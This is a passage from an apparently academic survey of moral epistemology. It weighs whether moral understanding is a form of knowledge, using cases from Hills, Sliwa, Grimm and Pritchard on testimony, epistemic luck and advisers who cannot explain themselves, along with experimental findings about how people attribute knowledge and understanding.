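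Sliwa could reply that the pupil doesn't really conceive of these possibilities and only knows the words for them. That may well be right, but then the ability to conceive of them plays much of the role that Hills gives to grasp. Sliwa's measure is most convincing when someone lacks information, as Eleanor does about farms, and less convincing when they have the information but don't see how one part bears on another.

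### Whether a person must draw the inference herself

A natural compromise is that understanding is knowledge a person has worked out for herself. On this view, the pupil knows that the theorem follows but does not understand why, because he never drew the inference. Sliwa rejects the moral version with two cases.

Yasmin has just joined a group of animal rights activists who have researched farming and slaughter in detail. She heard part of a documentary while driving and remembers only that it called modern animal farming cruel. From this she inferred that eating animals is wrong. If the cruelty of farming does make eating animals wrong, she drew the right moral conclusion from the right reason. Yet she knows very little compared with the activists, and Sliwa would not say that Yasmin understands why eating meat is wrong.

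Samir has met his best friend's new boyfriend and has a bad feeling about him. His friend is infatuated and will certainly ask what he thinks. Samir sees that honesty matters to their friendship and to his friend's wellbeing, but also that the truth could hurt his friend and damage the friendship. He cannot decide which considerations weigh more, so he asks someone whose moral judgement he trusts. That person tells him, correctly, that the reasons for telling the truth are stronger, especially his friend's wellbeing. Sliwa thinks Samir now understands why he should tell the truth, even though someone else drew the inference for him.

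Yasmin's case shows that one correct inference is not enough for understanding, but Hills can agree, because Yasmin would presumably do badly with questions about fish or well-kept animals. Samir's case is a bigger problem for Hills, though people may disagree about it. He already saw why each consideration mattered, so he had done most of the reasoning before he asked for help. It is less clear whether he understands why his friend's wellbeing outweighs the risk to the friendship or only knows that it does. One test would be to change the case slightly, for example by making the friend more fragile or the bad feeling fainter, and see whether Samir could judge it without asking again.

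### The next case

Hills replies to the reductionists that no amount of propositional knowledge guarantees that a person will judge the next case correctly. However much Mary tells Eleanor, someone can ask Eleanor about an animal or a kind of farm that she and Mary have never discussed.

Morita supports this with an example from chemistry. Alice reads in a reliable textbook that ammonia molecules are polar (their electric charge is unevenly distributed) because they are shaped like a pyramid with a triangular base. She has good grounds for trusting the book, so she knows that the shape causes the polarity. But if she then learns that water molecules are bent, she may not be able to conclude that water is polar too. She gained her knowledge through her ability to recognise a good textbook, whereas understanding would give her the ability to infer polarity from shape. Morita thinks that reductionists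 who say that knowledge also requires abilities have confused these two abilities.

Khalifa, in *EMU Defended*, responds to a similar case about flight. One person has learned by rote that an aeroplane can fly because the air pressure above its wings differs from the pressure below, but she cannot explain how a hang-glider stays up. A second person can explain both. Mark Newman, who devised the comparison, thinks the second person has know-how that no amount of propositional knowledge could provide. Khalifa answers that the second person simply knows more explanations, because she also knows that a difference in pressure keeps hang-gliders up. She may also know in more detail how pressure and flight are connected. Khalifa accepts that understanding involves abilities, but thinks they are only the reliable abilities involved in knowing a correct explanation, such as designing an experiment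 or judging which of two explanations is simpler. He thinks the burden of proof is on anyone who wants to add a further state called understanding.

One difficulty for Khalifa is that the second person may never have thought about hang-gliders before anyone mentioned them. If she works out the explanation only when someone asks, her extra knowledge results from her understanding, so it can't be what that understanding consisted of. A reductionist could say that she knew the explanation tacitly all along, as most people know that nobody has ever played chess on Neptune, though few have considered it. But the main reason to credit her with this tacit knowledge is that she would answer correctly if asked, and the reductionist was trying to explain that ability.

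Khalifa's point about abilities faces a different problem. He says that explanatory abilities are reliable only if they allow people to tell correct explanations from incorrect ones. If knowing an explanation always requires being able to do this oneself, the person who learned by rote doesn't know why aeroplanes fly, and the example doesn't separate knowing why from understanding why. But then people could no longer gain ordinary knowledge of why something is so by trusting an expert. If trusting an expert is enough, Morita's distinction applies, and the abilities involved in knowing differ from those that matter for understanding. The first option is coherent, but it replaces the ordinary conception of knowledge with a more demanding one, and Hills argued only that understanding differs from knowledge on the ordinary conception.

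### Knowledge of a connection instead of a proposition

In *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, Grimm later changed his account of what someone knows when they understand something. He draws on a debate about how people know necessary truths. Someone can learn from a calculator that 207 + 86 = 293, and from an authority that this is necessarily true, without seeing that the sum couldn't be anything else. Laurence BonJour came to think that a person who does see this sees the relation itself, and that the proposition describing it comes second. He credited Paul Boghossian, who had drawn a lesson from Lewis Carroll's dialogue between Achilles and the Tortoise. The Tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but not the conclusion. Achilles adds another premise, that if the first premises are true then the conclusion is too. The Tortoise accepts this but still does not draw the conclusion.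 Seeing that a conclusion follows is different from accepting another premise, and Grimm's pupil, like the Tortoise, doesn't see that it follows.

Grimm proposes that there are likewise two ways to know a cause. In his example, a boy whose house has burned down hears from the fire chief that faulty wiring was to blame. The boy might accept this without thinking further, or he might grasp how the fire depended on the wiring and see that there would have been no fire if the wires had been sound. Only the second way gives him understanding, though less than the fire chief has. Similarly, a cook understands why her eyes are watering if she sees that the onions are the cause. A chemist who knows which sulphur compounds are responsible understands it better, and can predict that another vegetable containing them would have the same effect.

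The proposal can cover morality because Grimm takes "cause" to include other kinds of dependence. For example, St Francis was good because he was benevolent. His goodness depended on his benevolence, though his benevolence did not cause it in the way a spark causes a fire.

Grimm is not sure that anyone can know a cause in the first way. A boy who stops there may only be parroting the words, or may believe only that whatever the fire chief said is true. But Morita points out that anyone who knows what "because" means can say that the fire would not have happened without the faulty wiring. Eleanor can equally say that if farming were not cruel, this reason against eating meat would disappear. So if Grimm counts this as a small degree of understanding, he has to grant that Eleanor has some, and he still needs something more to explain what Mary can do with fish.

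Grimm's proposal brings the two sides closer. He still calls the state knowledge, but nobody can get it by simply accepting sentences, and a person who has it can usually say what would happen if things were different. That is most of what Hills wants. Sliwa is further from Hills, because she holds that the teacher and the pupil are in the same kind of mental state and differ only in what they know.

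### What the words "know" and "understand" show

Sliwa agrees with Hills that it sounds natural, and even true, to say that Eleanor knows why eating meat is wrong but doesn't understand why. Her explanation is that the speaker is comparing Eleanor with Mary, and in that context Eleanor needs to know a lot to count as understanding. The sentence about Eleanor is therefore not evidence for either side.

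Sliwa offers two observations in favour of reductionism. If Eleanor knows why eating meat is wrong but doesn't understand why, there seems to be something about why it's wrong that she doesn't know. It is also odd to say that Lucy knows everything there is to know about the extinction of the dinosaurs and then add that she understands why they died out. If understanding were a separate state, the addition should be informative.

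Palmira replies that speakers ordinarily presuppose, falsely, that knowing why and understanding why are the same. This presupposition would explain why the remark about Lucy sounds redundant, but it would also make the sentence about Eleanor sound like a contradiction, and nobody in the debate thinks it does. A simpler reply is that the remark about Lucy sounds redundant because people already expect a leading scholar to understand her subject. It would also sound redundant to say that a concert pianist can play anything ever written for the piano and then add that she can play scales. Sliwa's first observation is harder to explain away, though a nonreductionist might say that people who fail to understand usually lack some knowledge, so the inference is reliable but not valid.

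Degrees don't settle the matter either, since both sides can explain them. Evidence from other languages is also inconclusive, although Hills relies on languages that have two verbs. With the help of bilingual acquaintances, Riaz found about five Urdu words for "knowledge". One of them, *samajh*, translates both "knowledge why" and "understanding why", and she could not find a context in which it translated only one of the two. Her inquiry was informal, but it shows that not every language draws the line where English does. Still, whether a language has one word or two is weak evidence for either side. English has separate words for hills and mountains, which differ mainly in size, and a single verb, "know", for knowing a fact and knowing a person, which French speakers distinguish as *savoir* and *connaître*.

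### Whether telling can pass understanding on

Boyd, in *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, argues that philosophers have wrongly treated all testimony as deference. Someone who knows nothing about the painter Frida Kahlo and hears that she died in 1954 relies almost entirely on the speaker. In cooperative testimony, what the listener already thinks also plays a significant part in explaining and justifying her new belief.

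One of his examples is about Sascha, who thinks it is wrong to eat intelligent creatures because the value of their lives outweighs the pleasure of eating them. When he orders cuttlefish at a restaurant, his sister Audrey tells him he shouldn't eat them because they are really smart. He can fit this into reasons he already grasps, so he immediately understands why. Another example is about Sarah, a child who knows that it is wrong to hit her sister because it hurts her. She doesn't consider that her brother can suffer too until her mother tells her that hitting him is just as wrong.

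Boyd argues that Audrey's testimony helps to justify Sascha's understanding, as well as giving him a fact about cuttlefish from which he infers the rest. Similarly, if Sarah stopped trusting her mother's moral advice, she would give up the belief about her brother and lose her understanding with it. By contrast, a logic student who finds a proof after his professor suggests trying a different kind would still understand it even if he learned that the professor had not been paying attention.

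This shows that Sarah's understanding can depend on trust, but not that the grasp itself came from her mother, since Sarah already saw how pain counts against hitting someone. Boyd's view is compatible with both reductionism and nonreductionism, as he intends.

Croce also thinks that telling can pass on understanding, and concludes that both sides should stop using transmission as an argument. Almost anyone can grasp some explanations at once. If a man says he has to leave Rome today because a dear friend is getting married in London tomorrow, his listener understands why. Other explanations are easy only for people with the right background. If Peter already knows about intellectual property and can connect it with stealing, Emily's one sentence is enough for him to understand why plagiarism is wrong. A younger child would need a different explanation, and part of Emily's job is to find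 one that suits her listener. In each case the listener has to do the grasping, but can do it just by making sense of the words.

If Croce is right, telling can sometimes pass on understanding, so nonreductionists can't argue that understanding must differ from knowledge on the grounds that telling never passes it on. Nor can reductionists claim that only they can explain how telling sometimes does. Hills can keep her more modest claim that understanding is usually harder to pass on than knowledge. But Sliwa's example of the doctor and the layperson shows that what people learn from a plain statement of fact also depends on what they already know, so this difference isn't enough to show that understanding and knowledge are different states.

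## The one accurate textbook, and understanding reached by luck

Eleanor seems to know why eating meat is wrong without understanding why, but another of Hills's examples seems to show the reverse. A school hands out a set of history textbooks to a class. All but one are extremely inaccurate, and one pupil gets the accurate copy by chance. She reads that Stalin was responsible for the deaths of millions of people and concludes that he was evil. Hills thinks the pupil understands why he was evil but does not know why. If Hills is right, understanding cannot be any amount of knowledge.

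Hills argues for the two verdicts separately. The pupil does not know that Stalin killed millions, because she could easily have had a different book and believed it. So she also does not know that this is why he was evil. But she correctly believes that it is why, and she can draw the same kind of conclusion in similar cases. She therefore has the cognitive control that Hills thinks constitutes grasp, regardless of how she got her facts.

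### Gettier luck and environmental luck

In 1963 Edmund Gettier published examples suggesting that a person can have a justified true belief and still not know. In a well-known example, a man sees a rock shaped like a sheep and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. There is one, but it is hidden from view. His belief is true only by luck, because the sheep has nothing to do with why he holds it. This kind of luck is called Gettier luck.

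Alvin Goldman's fake barn example involves a different kind of luck. Henry is driving through an area full of fake barns that look real from the road. He happens to look at the only real one and believes that it is a barn. His belief comes directly from seeing a real barn, but he would have been wrong if he had looked at one of the fakes. Pritchard calls this environmental luck because it concerns only the person's surroundings.

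Pritchard thinks environmental luck destroys knowledge but not understanding. In his example, a man finds his house in flames and asks someone who looks like the fire officer in charge what caused the fire. She is a real fire officer and gives him the right answer. But other people nearby are dressed as fire officers for a fancy dress party, and he could easily have asked one of them and got a false answer. Pritchard concludes that the man understands why his house burned down but does not know why. Hills modelled the textbook case on this one.

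Kvanvig goes further. He imagines someone who can correctly answer any question about why the Comanche dominated the southern plains of North America. She learned it all from accurate books, though most books on the subject were wrong. Kvanvig thinks she understands this history without knowing it. On his view, once a person's beliefs are true, understanding depends only on how she connects them, not on how she acquired them. He says the same about Swampman, a creature that lightning assembles by chance from stray particles, with a great many true beliefs already in place.

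Hills seems to side with Kvanvig. In a footnote that Riaz quotes, she considers a pupil whose own book is extremely inaccurate but happens to be right about Stalin's killings. Although this is Gettier luck, Hills is inclined to say the pupil understands why Stalin was evil.

Grimm argues against Kvanvig with two examples. In one, the CIA slips a hallucinogen into Albert's coffee. Albert hallucinates that his dog bumps into a table and a vase crashes to the floor, and by coincidence exactly this is happening in front of him. Grimm thinks Albert doesn't understand why the vase fell, because the drug could just as easily have made him see a cat or a frisbee hit the table.

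The other example involves environmental luck. Becky sees a chestnut shatter as a blacksmith's hammer hits it, and she correctly concludes that the blow shattered it. But the blacksmith usually heats the anvil until the chestnuts explode by themselves, and he times his hammer to graze each one as it explodes. Today he forgot to heat the anvil. Becky would have been wrong on almost any other day, and Grimm thinks she does not understand why this chestnut shattered.

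The table sets out the resulting positions.

| | Gettier luck | Environmental luck |
|---|---|---|
| Kvanvig | Understanding without knowledge | Understanding without knowledge |
| Hills | Understanding without knowledge | Understanding without knowledge |
| Pritchard | Neither | Understanding without knowledge |
| Grimm | Neither | Both or neither, depending on the details |
| Riaz | Neither | Probably both |

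Becky was lucky to be right about what explains what, since on another day she would have blamed the hammer for something the heat had caused. The pupil with the good textbook was lucky only in her historical facts. Whichever book she had opened, she would have seen that a man who needlessly killed millions was evil for that reason. So someone could agree with Grimm about Becky and still feel that the pupil understands.

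But reductionists can also use this difference to explain the feeling. The pupil knows that needlessly killing millions of people makes a ruler evil. She would know this even if every book in the school were wrong, so it doesn't depend on her luck. A reductionist can say that this is what she understands, and that people who credit her with understanding why Stalin was evil have this knowledge in mind.

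### Whether the pupil lacks knowledge

Riaz denies that the pupil clearly lacks knowledge. She borrows an example from John Hawthorne, in which six children each pick a book at random and look up the capital of Austria. Five of the books give the wrong city, and the sixth gives Vienna. When Hawthorne asks people which of the children knows the capital, or how many of them do, they tend to pick the child who learned "Vienna", although only luck gave her the right book. If she knows the capital, it is hard to see why the pupil doesn't know about Stalin. The question "Which of the children knows?" weakens this evidence, because it suggests that one of them does. Still, other philosophers share Riaz's doubts. Murata (2024), in *Epistemic luck in Goldman cases*, argues that environmental luck does not undermine knowledge in the way Gettier luck does.

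Pritchard denies that people have knowledge in such cases because he thinks knowledge requires safety. Roughly, a belief is safe if it would still have been true in nearly all the situations that could easily have arisen, provided the person formed it in the same way. Riaz questions whether the pupil's belief is unsafe. If she had read another book, she might have falsely believed that Stalin was the saviour of humanity. But this is a very different belief from the one she actually has, whereas Henry would have had the same false belief about every fake barn. Riaz suspects that philosophers can decide which false beliefs count only by first deciding whether the pupil knows. A defender of safety can fairly reply that any false answer to the question the person was trying to settle counts. On that test the pupil's belief is unsafe, but so is the belief of the child who learned "Vienna", and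 many people think that child knows.

Riaz's main objection is that Hills switches perspective on the case halfway through. Riaz compares it to the drawing that people can see as either a duck or a rabbit. Someone who focuses on the pupil reading a good book will think that she both knows and understands, while someone who focuses on all the bad books around her will think that she does neither. Hills judges understanding from the first perspective and knowledge from the second, which Riaz likens to claiming that the drawing shows a duck without a beak.

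This would be unfair to a philosopher with a reason for treating the two states differently. Carter, Pritchard and Shepherd (2019) give one in *Knowledge-how, Understanding-why and Epistemic Luck*. They hold that understanding why is an achievement, meaning a success due mainly to the person's ability, while knowledge need not be. A goalkeeper who saves a penalty deserves the credit even if the floodlights nearly failed as the ball came towards her. Similarly, the pupil might deserve credit for her conclusion even though she nearly had the wrong book. But Riaz notes that Hills's only reason for thinking the pupil lacks knowledge is the case's likeness to Pritchard's burning house. Hills also couldn't use the achievement defence for the pupil whose inaccurate book happened to be right, because that success is due mainly to coincidence.

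### Whether good reasoning is enough for understanding

In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Sliwa grants for the sake of argument that the pupil does not know why Stalin was evil, and asks why anyone should think she understands why he was. Hills answers that the pupil used her capacity for moral reasoning to reach a true belief. This answer assumes that anyone who uses that capacity to reach a true belief about why something is so thereby understands why it is so.

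Sliwa argues that the assumption fails for other capacities. A woman looks at what seems to be a red apple and believes there is a red apple in front of her. She is actually looking at an apple-shaped box with a real red apple hidden inside. She used her eyesight to reach a true belief, but she did not see that there was an apple in front of her. Similarly, the pupil can use her capacity for moral understanding to reach a true belief without understanding in this instance. Sliwa accepts that people are inclined to say that the pupil understands, but thinks they are responding to the capacity, which the pupil has just displayed by reasoning well.

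The apple example shows that the general assumption is false. It also counts against Hills's verdict on the inaccurate book, because both cases involve Gettier luck. It counts less against the case of the one accurate book. A closer comparison would be a table covered with apple-shaped boxes and one real apple, which the woman happens to look at. She certainly sees the apple, but it is about as hard to say whether she sees that it is an apple as whether Henry knows that he is looking at a barn. So Pritchard could accept everything Sliwa says about the box and still claim that understanding is compatible with environmental luck.

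In another variation on the textbook case, the pupil's evidence is defeated, meaning that something else she has learned gives her reason to distrust it. Her teacher has mistakenly told the class that all the books are unreliable, but she ignores this and believes what she reads. On the ordinary conception of knowledge, the teacher's warning prevents her from knowing why Stalin was evil. But she can still explain why he was evil and judge similar cases. If the six abilities are sufficient for understanding when the explanation is correct, as Hills suspects, then she understands why Stalin was evil.

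Yet in the footnote about the inaccurate book, Hills assumes that the pupil had no reason to distrust it and that she formed her belief reasonably. If understanding requires forming beliefs reasonably, the six abilities are not enough, and understanding, like knowledge, depends partly on how well a person's evidence supports her beliefs. If it doesn't, someone can understand why Stalin was evil even when her own evidence counts against her belief. Some will accept this, but it makes understanding an odd thing to look for in an adviser.

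### What people say about lucky cases

Kvanvig and Grimm both appeal to what it seems natural to say about their examples. Wilkenfeld, Plunkett and Lombrozo, in *Folk Attributions of Understanding*, tested this in five experiments. American adults recruited online read short stories and rated, on a seven-point scale, how far they agreed that the character "knows why" or "understands why" something happened. The researchers left out anyone who got a question about the story wrong.

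| Experiment | Participants | Lucky case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 154 | Becky sees the one chestnut that the hammer really shatters, or has a hallucination that matches what happens | Ratings stayed high for the lucky chestnut and fell to about the midpoint for the hallucination, with no difference between knowing and understanding |
| 2 | 46 | The same two stories, with each person rating both knowing and understanding | The same pattern |
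| 3 | 80 | Swampman can explain Mercury's orbit | Ratings fell slightly, and equally for both |
| 4 | 82 | Rebecca happens to pick the one accurate book about the Comanche | Luck made no difference, and people rated knowledge higher than understanding with or without it |
| 5 | 98 | Rebecca's book is by an author whose drug-induced hallucinations happen to match history | Ratings fell for both knowing why and understanding why |

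Kvanvig would predict that luck makes people less willing to attribute knowledge but not understanding, and none of the five experiments found this. Grimm was right that the two go together, though most participants disagreed with him about Becky and thought she both knew and understood. The one clear difference, in the fifth experiment, was in the opposite direction to Kvanvig's prediction. People were still fairly willing to say that Rebecca "knows the history" of the Comanche, but less willing to say that she "understands the history".

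The experiments used small samples, and their main conclusion rests on failing to find a difference, which is weaker evidence than finding one. In the first experiment, the researchers excluded 132 people for wrong answers, nearly as many as they kept, although including them did not change the overall pattern. None of the stories was about morality. In Hills's case, luck affects only a historical fact, not the moral reasoning, and people might judge it differently.

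The participants probably did not treat "knows why" and "understands why" as synonyms. Wilkenfeld, Plunkett and Lombrozo (2015), in *Depth and deference*, found that people distinguish the two when a character has only a shallow explanation. In one experiment, 99 people read about Edward, a student learning why the dinosaurs died out. Before he had heard of any connection with an asteroid, they rated both his knowledge and his understanding low. Once he could say that an asteroid was the cause, but nothing more, they rated his knowledge higher than his understanding, and the gap remained as he learned more. In another experiment, with 65 people, ratings of understanding were also better than ratings of knowledge at predicting whether people thought a character worth consulting about a related problem. So people treat understanding as requiring more than knowledge, but Hills's argument from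 luck needs cases where it requires less.

Philosophers may judge lucky cases differently from other people. Carter and colleagues analysed answers from 448 people, some of them recruited through philosophy blogs. In one story, Kate, a scientist, tests what caused a chemical reaction and happens to pick up the only instrument on the table that nobody has tampered with. Across all participants, luck made almost no difference to the average rating of Kate's understanding, which was 5.66 out of 7 when she was lucky and 5.57 when every instrument worked.

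The researchers then pooled the ratings for this story and a similar one. Participants with a master's degree or doctorate in philosophy gave knowledge an average rating of 4.73 with luck and 5.49 without it, while their ratings for understanding hardly changed, as Pritchard and Hills would expect. However, the effect of luck on knowledge ratings did not differ reliably between this group and the less trained participants. The 24 people who rated themselves as highly expert in epistemology gave lower ratings for both states when luck was involved, by about 1.2 points for understanding and 1.8 for knowledge. Those who claimed moderate expertise rated understanding higher when luck was involved, which no theory predicts.

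Carter and Pritchard, who had previously defended nonreductionism, suggest with Shepherd that trained philosophers' answers fit the view that understanding is an achievement. Another possible explanation is that people who study philosophy learn that fake barns are supposed to prevent knowledge, and apply this to similar stories. They are less likely to have learned a standard answer about understanding.

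Riaz's own inquiries were much less formal. She described cases like the one with the inaccurate book to family members and some patient friends, all native speakers of Urdu and none of them philosophers. She changed the subject matter to suit each person's interests. Most said that the person in the story did not understand, and one said that she both knew and understood. They all agreed that understanding without knowledge didn't make sense. When Riaz asked about cases like the one accurate textbook, they all thought that the person had both. Riaz doesn't say how many people she asked, and they knew her. Their agreement may also be partly due to the Urdu word *samajh*, which covers both states. Understanding without knowledge would sound contradictory to someone thinking of that word, even if the two states are distinct.

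Hills's comparison of understanding with know-how might help her here if know-how survives luck, but the evidence on that is mixed. Carter and colleagues told people about Charlie, who learns to change a lightbulb from the only genuine copy of a repair manual on a shelf of fakes. People were more inclined to say that Charlie knew how to do it when he had been lucky than when all the manuals were sound, which the researchers found hard to explain. Pavese, Henne and Beddor (2023), in *Epistemic Luck, Knowledge-How, and Intentional Action*, describe cases in which luck seems to undermine know-how, and report experiments that support this judgement. So even if grasp is a kind of know-how, it might not survive luck.

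### "She understands why, but she does not know why"

It sounds wrong to say that Jane understands why she ought to give to charity but doesn't know why. Sliwa gives this example and similar ones with "how" and "when". She thinks the oddity is worst with "that", as in the claim that Rahel understands that she ought to give but doesn't know it. Reductionists have a simple explanation, which is that these sentences are contradictions because understanding requires knowing.

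Hills admits that such sentences sound odd, but says this is only because they are unusual. Sliwa answers that unusual sentences do not generally sound odd in this way. For example, "The queen is wearing a hat made of pickles" is unusual, but there is nothing wrong with the sentence.

Sliwa also considers a better defence, that "understands" only suggests "knows", much as "I ate some of the cookies" suggests that some are left. But a speaker can cancel a suggestion like this by saying "I ate some of the cookies. In fact, I ate all of them." If "understands" only suggested "knows", it should be just as easy to add that Jane does not know why, but it isn't.

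A nonreductionist can explain the first-person version of the sentence without conceding anything. "I understand why Stalin was evil, and I don't know why he was evil" resembles "It is raining, and I don't know that it is raining", which sounds absurd even though both halves could be true. In each case the speaker asserts something and then denies being in a position to assert it. But this explanation doesn't cover the sentence about Jane, because "It is raining, and Jane doesn't know that it is raining" sounds normal.

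Hills's best hope is to tell the whole story first. After hearing about the one accurate book, someone might say, "Strictly speaking, she doesn't know why Stalin was evil, since she could so easily have had another book, but she does understand why." This sounds better than the bare sentence about Jane. But Sliwa can say that the listener now takes "understands" as praise for the pupil's reasoning, and so for her capacity. To rule out that reading, Hills would need a reason to think that the pupil has also achieved an instance of understanding. The abilities Hills mentions don't provide one, because the pupil would have the same abilities if she had read and believed a false account of Stalin.

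The luck argument therefore gives nonreductionism only weak support. It is strongest when the luck is environmental and the person reasons well from facts she was lucky to get right, but many people think that someone in this position has knowledge as well as understanding. When the luck is the kind found in Gettier cases, it is more plausible that she doesn't know, but correspondingly less plausible that she understands. Hills doesn't need the luck argument. Even if understanding requires knowledge, Eleanor may still know why eating meat is wrong without understanding why, and the argument that knowledge and understanding have different roles depends on people like her, not on the pupil with the accurate book.

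## The good adviser who cannot explain herself

Eleanor can say why eating meat is wrong but cannot judge a new case. Sliwa describes the opposite case in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*. Julie is honest, caring and kind, and she does the right thing in every situation she meets. She does it because it strikes her as right, and it strikes her as right because she responds to the morally relevant features of the situation. But when someone asks her to explain, she may only shrug and say that it is just the right thing to do, or that it would be unkind not to help. She may also be bad at judging abstract cases that others describe to her.

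Sliwa thinks that Julie has deep moral understanding and that her trouble explaining herself is an extreme form of a common difficulty. Everyone can see that it is wrong to drown babies in Coca-Cola for fun, but few people could say much about why.

Sliwa argues against what she calls the moral reasoning claim, which she finds in Hills's list of six abilities. This is the claim that the capacity for moral understanding is the capacity for moral reasoning. A person has the capacity for moral reasoning if she can follow moral explanations, draw the right conclusions from her evidence and give explanations of her own. If Julie has the capacity for moral understanding but can't do most of these things, the claim is false.

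### Two advisers with poor explanations

Riaz objects to the same list using two characters of her own. One of them, Tara, has read widely since she was young and observes people well, and her friends and family come to her for advice. She understands human situations very well, including their moral side. She also belongs to a deeply religious society that has always appreciated her, and she values its approval more than she realises. Without noticing, she puts her views in terms her neighbours would use. When someone asks why an act was wrong, she ties the relevant reasons to an oracle or the deity's will in such a convoluted way that she does not give the right explanation.

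Sara has little formal education and is not very articulate. But she has spent years listening to people's stories, advising them and seeing how her advice turned out, and her judgements are nuanced and mostly correct. (Sliwa uses the same name for someone who depends on advisers to tell her what is right.) Riaz calls people like Sara "silent experts" and compares them with the specialists who looked at an ancient Greek statue that the J. Paul Getty Museum was about to buy. Evelyn Harrison, a leading expert on Greek sculpture, sensed that something was wrong but couldn't say what. The art historian Federico Zeri found himself staring at the fingernails, which seemed wrong to him. A moral expert might say only that something is fishy, or that this act is just like another one that was clearly wrong.

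The table compares the three women on Hills's six abilities. Neither Sliwa nor Riaz discusses whether the women can follow other people's explanations, but nothing in the stories suggests that they can't.

| Ability | Julie | Tara | Sara |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Follow an explanation | Probably | Probably | Probably |
| 2. Explain in her own words | Hardly at all | Yes, but wrongly | Hardly at all |
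| 3. Draw the conclusion from the reason | Yes in real situations, perhaps not in abstract ones | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Do the same in similar cases | Yes in real situations, perhaps not in abstract ones | Yes | Yes |
| 5. Give the right explanation of a verdict | Hardly at all | No | Hardly at all |
| 6. Do the same in similar cases | Hardly at all | No | Hardly at all |

Hills's list therefore combines two skills, judging and explaining, that usually go together but need not. This limits how far Julie's case counts against nonreductionism, because Hills's argument from roles depends mostly on the fact that people who understand can judge new cases, which Julie can do. A nonreductionist could drop the requirement to explain and keep the rest. Dishaw discusses the view that moral understanding is understanding why some moral proposition is true, and he notes that this view does not require a person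 to be able to articulate why the proposition is true.

Tara is a harder case, partly for Riaz. Riaz holds that someone who thinks Hitler was evil because an oracle says so does not understand why he was evil. To credit Tara with understanding, Riaz has to say that the oracle affects only how Tara presents her judgements, not how she reaches them. Aristotle points out in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that a person can arrive at what he ought to do through a false middle term (the term that the two premises share), and he denies that this counts as deliberating well. Tara would be in this position if she judged an act wrong because she thought the deity disliked it. One way to find out whether she reasons like this would be to see what she advises when the oracle approves of something cruel.

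Suppose Tara still advises against the act. She then responds to its cruelty, but sincerely explains its wrongness by the deity's will. Riaz equates understanding why with knowing that p because q, so she must say that Tara knows the act is wrong because it is cruel, even though Tara would give a different explanation if asked. This is possible, since people can know things they fail to acknowledge. But it is easier to describe Tara as having an ability to judge than as knowing a proposition she never states, which fits Hills's view better than Riaz's.

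### Advice by example and by questions

Someone might reply that Julie is admirable but lacks moral understanding, because people who have it can give good advice, and giving advice means explaining. Sliwa finds the basis for this reply in Hills's article *The Intellectuals and the Virtues*. Sliwa agrees that people with great moral understanding are usually good advisers, but denies that they must advise by explaining.

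Julie can show people what to do. Her friends see how she manages to be both honest and kind, and when they are unsure, they can imagine how she would handle the situation. She can also ask questions. In Sliwa's example, a friend dreads a family reunion because of a quarrelsome relative and can't decide whether to make a scene or let things go. Julie listens patiently, then asks what the friend thinks she should do, how these conflicts usually unfold and who else will be there. Julie never tells her what to do, but the questions draw attention to things the friend had missed. The friend realises that she can defuse the provocation without distressing the rest of the family, and she leaves knowing what she should do and why.

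In Hills's terms for teaching, this looks like propagation, which gives people first-hand knowledge, rather than transmission. If Julie had just given her friend a good explanation, the friend might have ended up like Eleanor, with a reason she could repeat but not apply.

Yet the better Julie's questions are, the harder it is to believe that she can't explain herself. If she asks who else will be at the reunion, she presumably thinks a scene might upset them, and she could say so. Sliwa could answer that noticing that something matters is easier than saying how it should affect a decision. A piano teacher may stop a pupil at the right bar and ask her to listen again without being able to say what was wrong. Still, someone who can steer a conversation this well is probably more articulate than the woman who only shrugs. The example mainly shows that an adviser doesn't have to lecture.

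Teaching by example fits the shrugging Julie better, but it is less dependable. Suppose she says nothing when a colleague makes a mistake in a meeting, because she knows his father has just died. A friend who admires her might conclude that it is unkind to correct colleagues in public. A one-sentence explanation from Julie would have prevented the misunderstanding. People also sometimes need reasons they can give to others, as members of a hospital committee do when they decide who gets a scarce drug. And if Hannon is right that people talk about understanding to identify good explainers, they have little reason to say that Julie understands, however good her example is.

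### How Hills could respond

Hills can say that Julie has implicit understanding, like the cook who refuses meat from certain farms but can't say what is wrong with it. This describes both Julie and Sara well. But Hills also holds that moral understanding requires all six abilities, and three of them are abilities to give explanations. If implicit understanding is real understanding, only explicit understanding requires those three.

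The reasoning that remains may be minimal. Sliwa notes that some philosophers count a suitable causal transition from one mental state to another as reasoning, even if the person does nothing deliberate. In this sense, Julie reasons whenever she notices that someone is upset and concludes that she should help. Sliwa does not object to this, but she rejects the claim that understanding requires reasoning in a fuller sense, as something the person herself does. Hills would give up much of that claim if she relied on implicit understanding.

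Hills could also reply that understanding comes in degrees. According to Riaz, she thinks that someone understands better the more fully she meets each of the six conditions, and doesn't understand at all if she completely fails one. "It would be unkind not to help" is an explanation of sorts, so Julie may not completely fail. But it is unclear how well she understands, since she judges far better than most people and explains far worse. If her weakest ability sets the limit, a clever student with poor judgement might understand more than she does. If judging counts for more, Hills needs to say why explaining is a condition. Sliwa mentions philosophers with the opposite profile, who reason very well about complicated cases of fairness and equality but don't notice gender inequality in front of them.

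In *The Intellectuals and the Virtues*, Hills argues that a morally virtuous person must always be able to grasp, explicitly and consciously, the reasons why her action is right. The philosopher Julia Annas had defended the same view, but Hills thinks Annas's argument fails and offers further support of her own. Hills can therefore allow that Julie is partly virtuous and implicitly understands a great deal, while denying that she is fully virtuous.

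This position is coherent, and Julie would almost certainly be better off if she could explain herself. She could correct the friend who misread her silence and check her own judgements when they seemed doubtful. But this doesn't show that explaining is part of understanding. A surgeon who can teach is more useful to a hospital than one who can't, though both may be equally good at operating.

### Understanding as the ability to acquire moral knowledge

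Sliwa proposes the Moral Knowledge Account in place of the moral reasoning claim. On this account, a person has the capacity for moral understanding if, and to the degree that, she is able to acquire moral knowledge, such as knowing that a remark is sexist, what the fair thing to do is, or why an act is wrong. To have this ability, she needs one or more psychological mechanisms that, when they work correctly, give her moral knowledge once she has the relevant evidence. Sliwa compares the ability to perfect pitch, which lets someone know which note is playing just by hearing it.

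Perfect pitch depends on hearing, but people can acquire moral knowledge through perception, imagination, intuition, emotion or reasoning, and may rely on these to different extents. Someone who reasons badly may make up for it by being emotionally attuned to what matters. Sliwa also cites Jeannette Kennett, who argues that people with Asperger's syndrome can learn to make highly reliable moral judgments through explicit reasoning. Experience can also extend a person's capacity for moral knowledge, as witnessing an execution did for George Orwell.

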